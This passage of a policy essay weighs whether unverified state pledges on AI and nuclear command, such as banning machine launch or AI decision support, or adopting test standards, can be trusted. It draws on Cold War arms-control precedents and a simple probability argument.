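Self-interest explains most of the difference. In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev both wanted Soviet weapons under firm control before the country broke apart, and neither needed nuclear artillery in a Europe without the Warsaw Pact. The Soviet Union copied locks because they protected Soviet leaders from their own officers. The United States had already decided it could do without biological weapons when it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union broke the convention because its military still wanted the weapons and expected not to be caught.

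Promises were also easier to check if breaking them left traces. Sailors and foreign governments could tell whether American nuclear weapons had left a ship or an allied base, even without a formal inspection, but nobody outside a missile force could tell whether its targets had changed.

A third condition is that the other side does not have to stake its security on the commitment, since commitments that require this are fragile. The United States was safer if the Soviet Union adopted locks but lost little if it did not, because Washington did not reduce its defences on the assumption that the locks existed.

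| Commitment | Own interest in keeping it | Traces of a breach | Harm to others who rely on it falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 reductions | Strong at the time | Some | Moderate |
| 1994 detargeting | Weak but costless | None | Small, unless it reduced concern about alert levels |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Strong for the United States, weak for the Soviet Union | Few | Large |
| Knowledge about locks | Strong | Few | Small |
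| No machine launch | Strong for states with secure forces, weak for others | Few | Large in a crisis |
| No AI in decision support | Weak | Very few | Moderate |
| Test standards for nuclear AI | Fairly strong | Some, in documents and delays | Small |

A promise not to let machines launch nuclear weapons most resembles the Biological Weapons Convention, because a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might make the promise and build an automatic system anyway. NATO planners who believed such a promise from Russia might strike military communications near Moscow with conventional missiles. If Russia were running a Perimeter-like system with no officer making the final decision, the strike would help meet one of the conditions for nuclear retaliation.

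An unverified ban on AI in decision support would be weaker still. Armed forces want the software, each would suspect the others of using it, and analysts could break the ban without thinking they were cheating. Soviet scientists in the biological programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Officials who suspected a rival of using AI to prepare strike options could easily reason the same way.

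Test standards meet the conditions best. A military has its own reasons to test a warning filter, and auditors and legislators can hold it to a published standard. If it secretly skipped a test, its rivals would face a greater risk of a mistaken launch, but they would not have disarmed in return. However, a standard does little to reassure rivals. Its main benefit is preventing errors, which helps other countries whether or not they know about it.

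The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), an article in the November issue of the association's magazine, calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into "operational safeguards". The precedents support this for promises to drill crews or keep sensors independent, which have a good chance of being kept without inspection. But adding detail to a promise to give up an advantage a country wants does not make the promise more reliable.

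### Whether false reassurance is worse than none

In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former officer in the Pentagon's nuclear command centre calls arms control without verification "theater". He would base treaties on what others can observe, such as military deployments, rather than on inspecting "every line of code". The worry is that a false promise can do more harm than no promise, because people who believe it may stop looking for the danger, cut their own safeguards, or take risks they would otherwise avoid.

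Detargeting gives this worry some support. In his State of the Union address on 24 January 1995, Clinton said that not a single Russian missile was pointed at the children of America. The next day, the Norwegian rocket set off an alarm in the Russian warning system. Clinton's statement may have been accurate, but a listener would have concluded that the danger of a sudden launch had gone, even though both countries still had missiles ready to fire within minutes.

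The risk can be put as a simple condition. Suppose that relying on a promise brings a benefit *r* if it is true and a loss *x* if it is false, and that *v* is the chance that it is false. Relying on it makes sense only if

*v* < *r* / (*r* + *x*)

If the loss from relying on a false promise is nine times the benefit of relying on a true one, a government should rely on the promise only when it is more than 90 percent sure the promise is true. For a promise about machine launch, the loss could be far more than nine times the benefit, so almost no unverified promise of this kind would justify taking extra military risks.

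But a government can accept a promise without relying on it. NATO could welcome a Russian commitment to human control and still plan as if Perimeter were switched on. The commitment would then do no harm, and it might help inside Russia, where an officer who opposed automation could cite it. Russia would also face more serious consequences if it were caught breaking the commitment. After Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain could confront Moscow with a breach of a treaty it had signed, and Western experts gained access to some civilian sites, though not to the military laboratories.

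Asking for a promise can also be informative. Suppose outsiders think there is an 80 percent chance that a state has no automatic launch system. A state without one would sign a pledge 95 percent of the time, and a state with one would sign 60 percent of the time. If the state signs, the chance that it has no such system rises only to 86 percent. If it refuses, the chance falls to 33 percent. Critics of unverified agreements are right that a signature is weak evidence, because cheaters sign too, but they tend to overlook that a refusal is stronger evidence.

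The Townhall columnist does not entirely follow his own rule. His list of limits worth negotiating includes test standards, confidence-building measures, and a ban on autonomous authorization of a strategic attack, though nobody could observe such an authorization until it was too late. He could defend these as commitments the United States would want to keep anyway, as long as he insisted that no American safeguard depend on a rival's word and that a president who announces such a pledge also say plainly that nobody has been able to check it.
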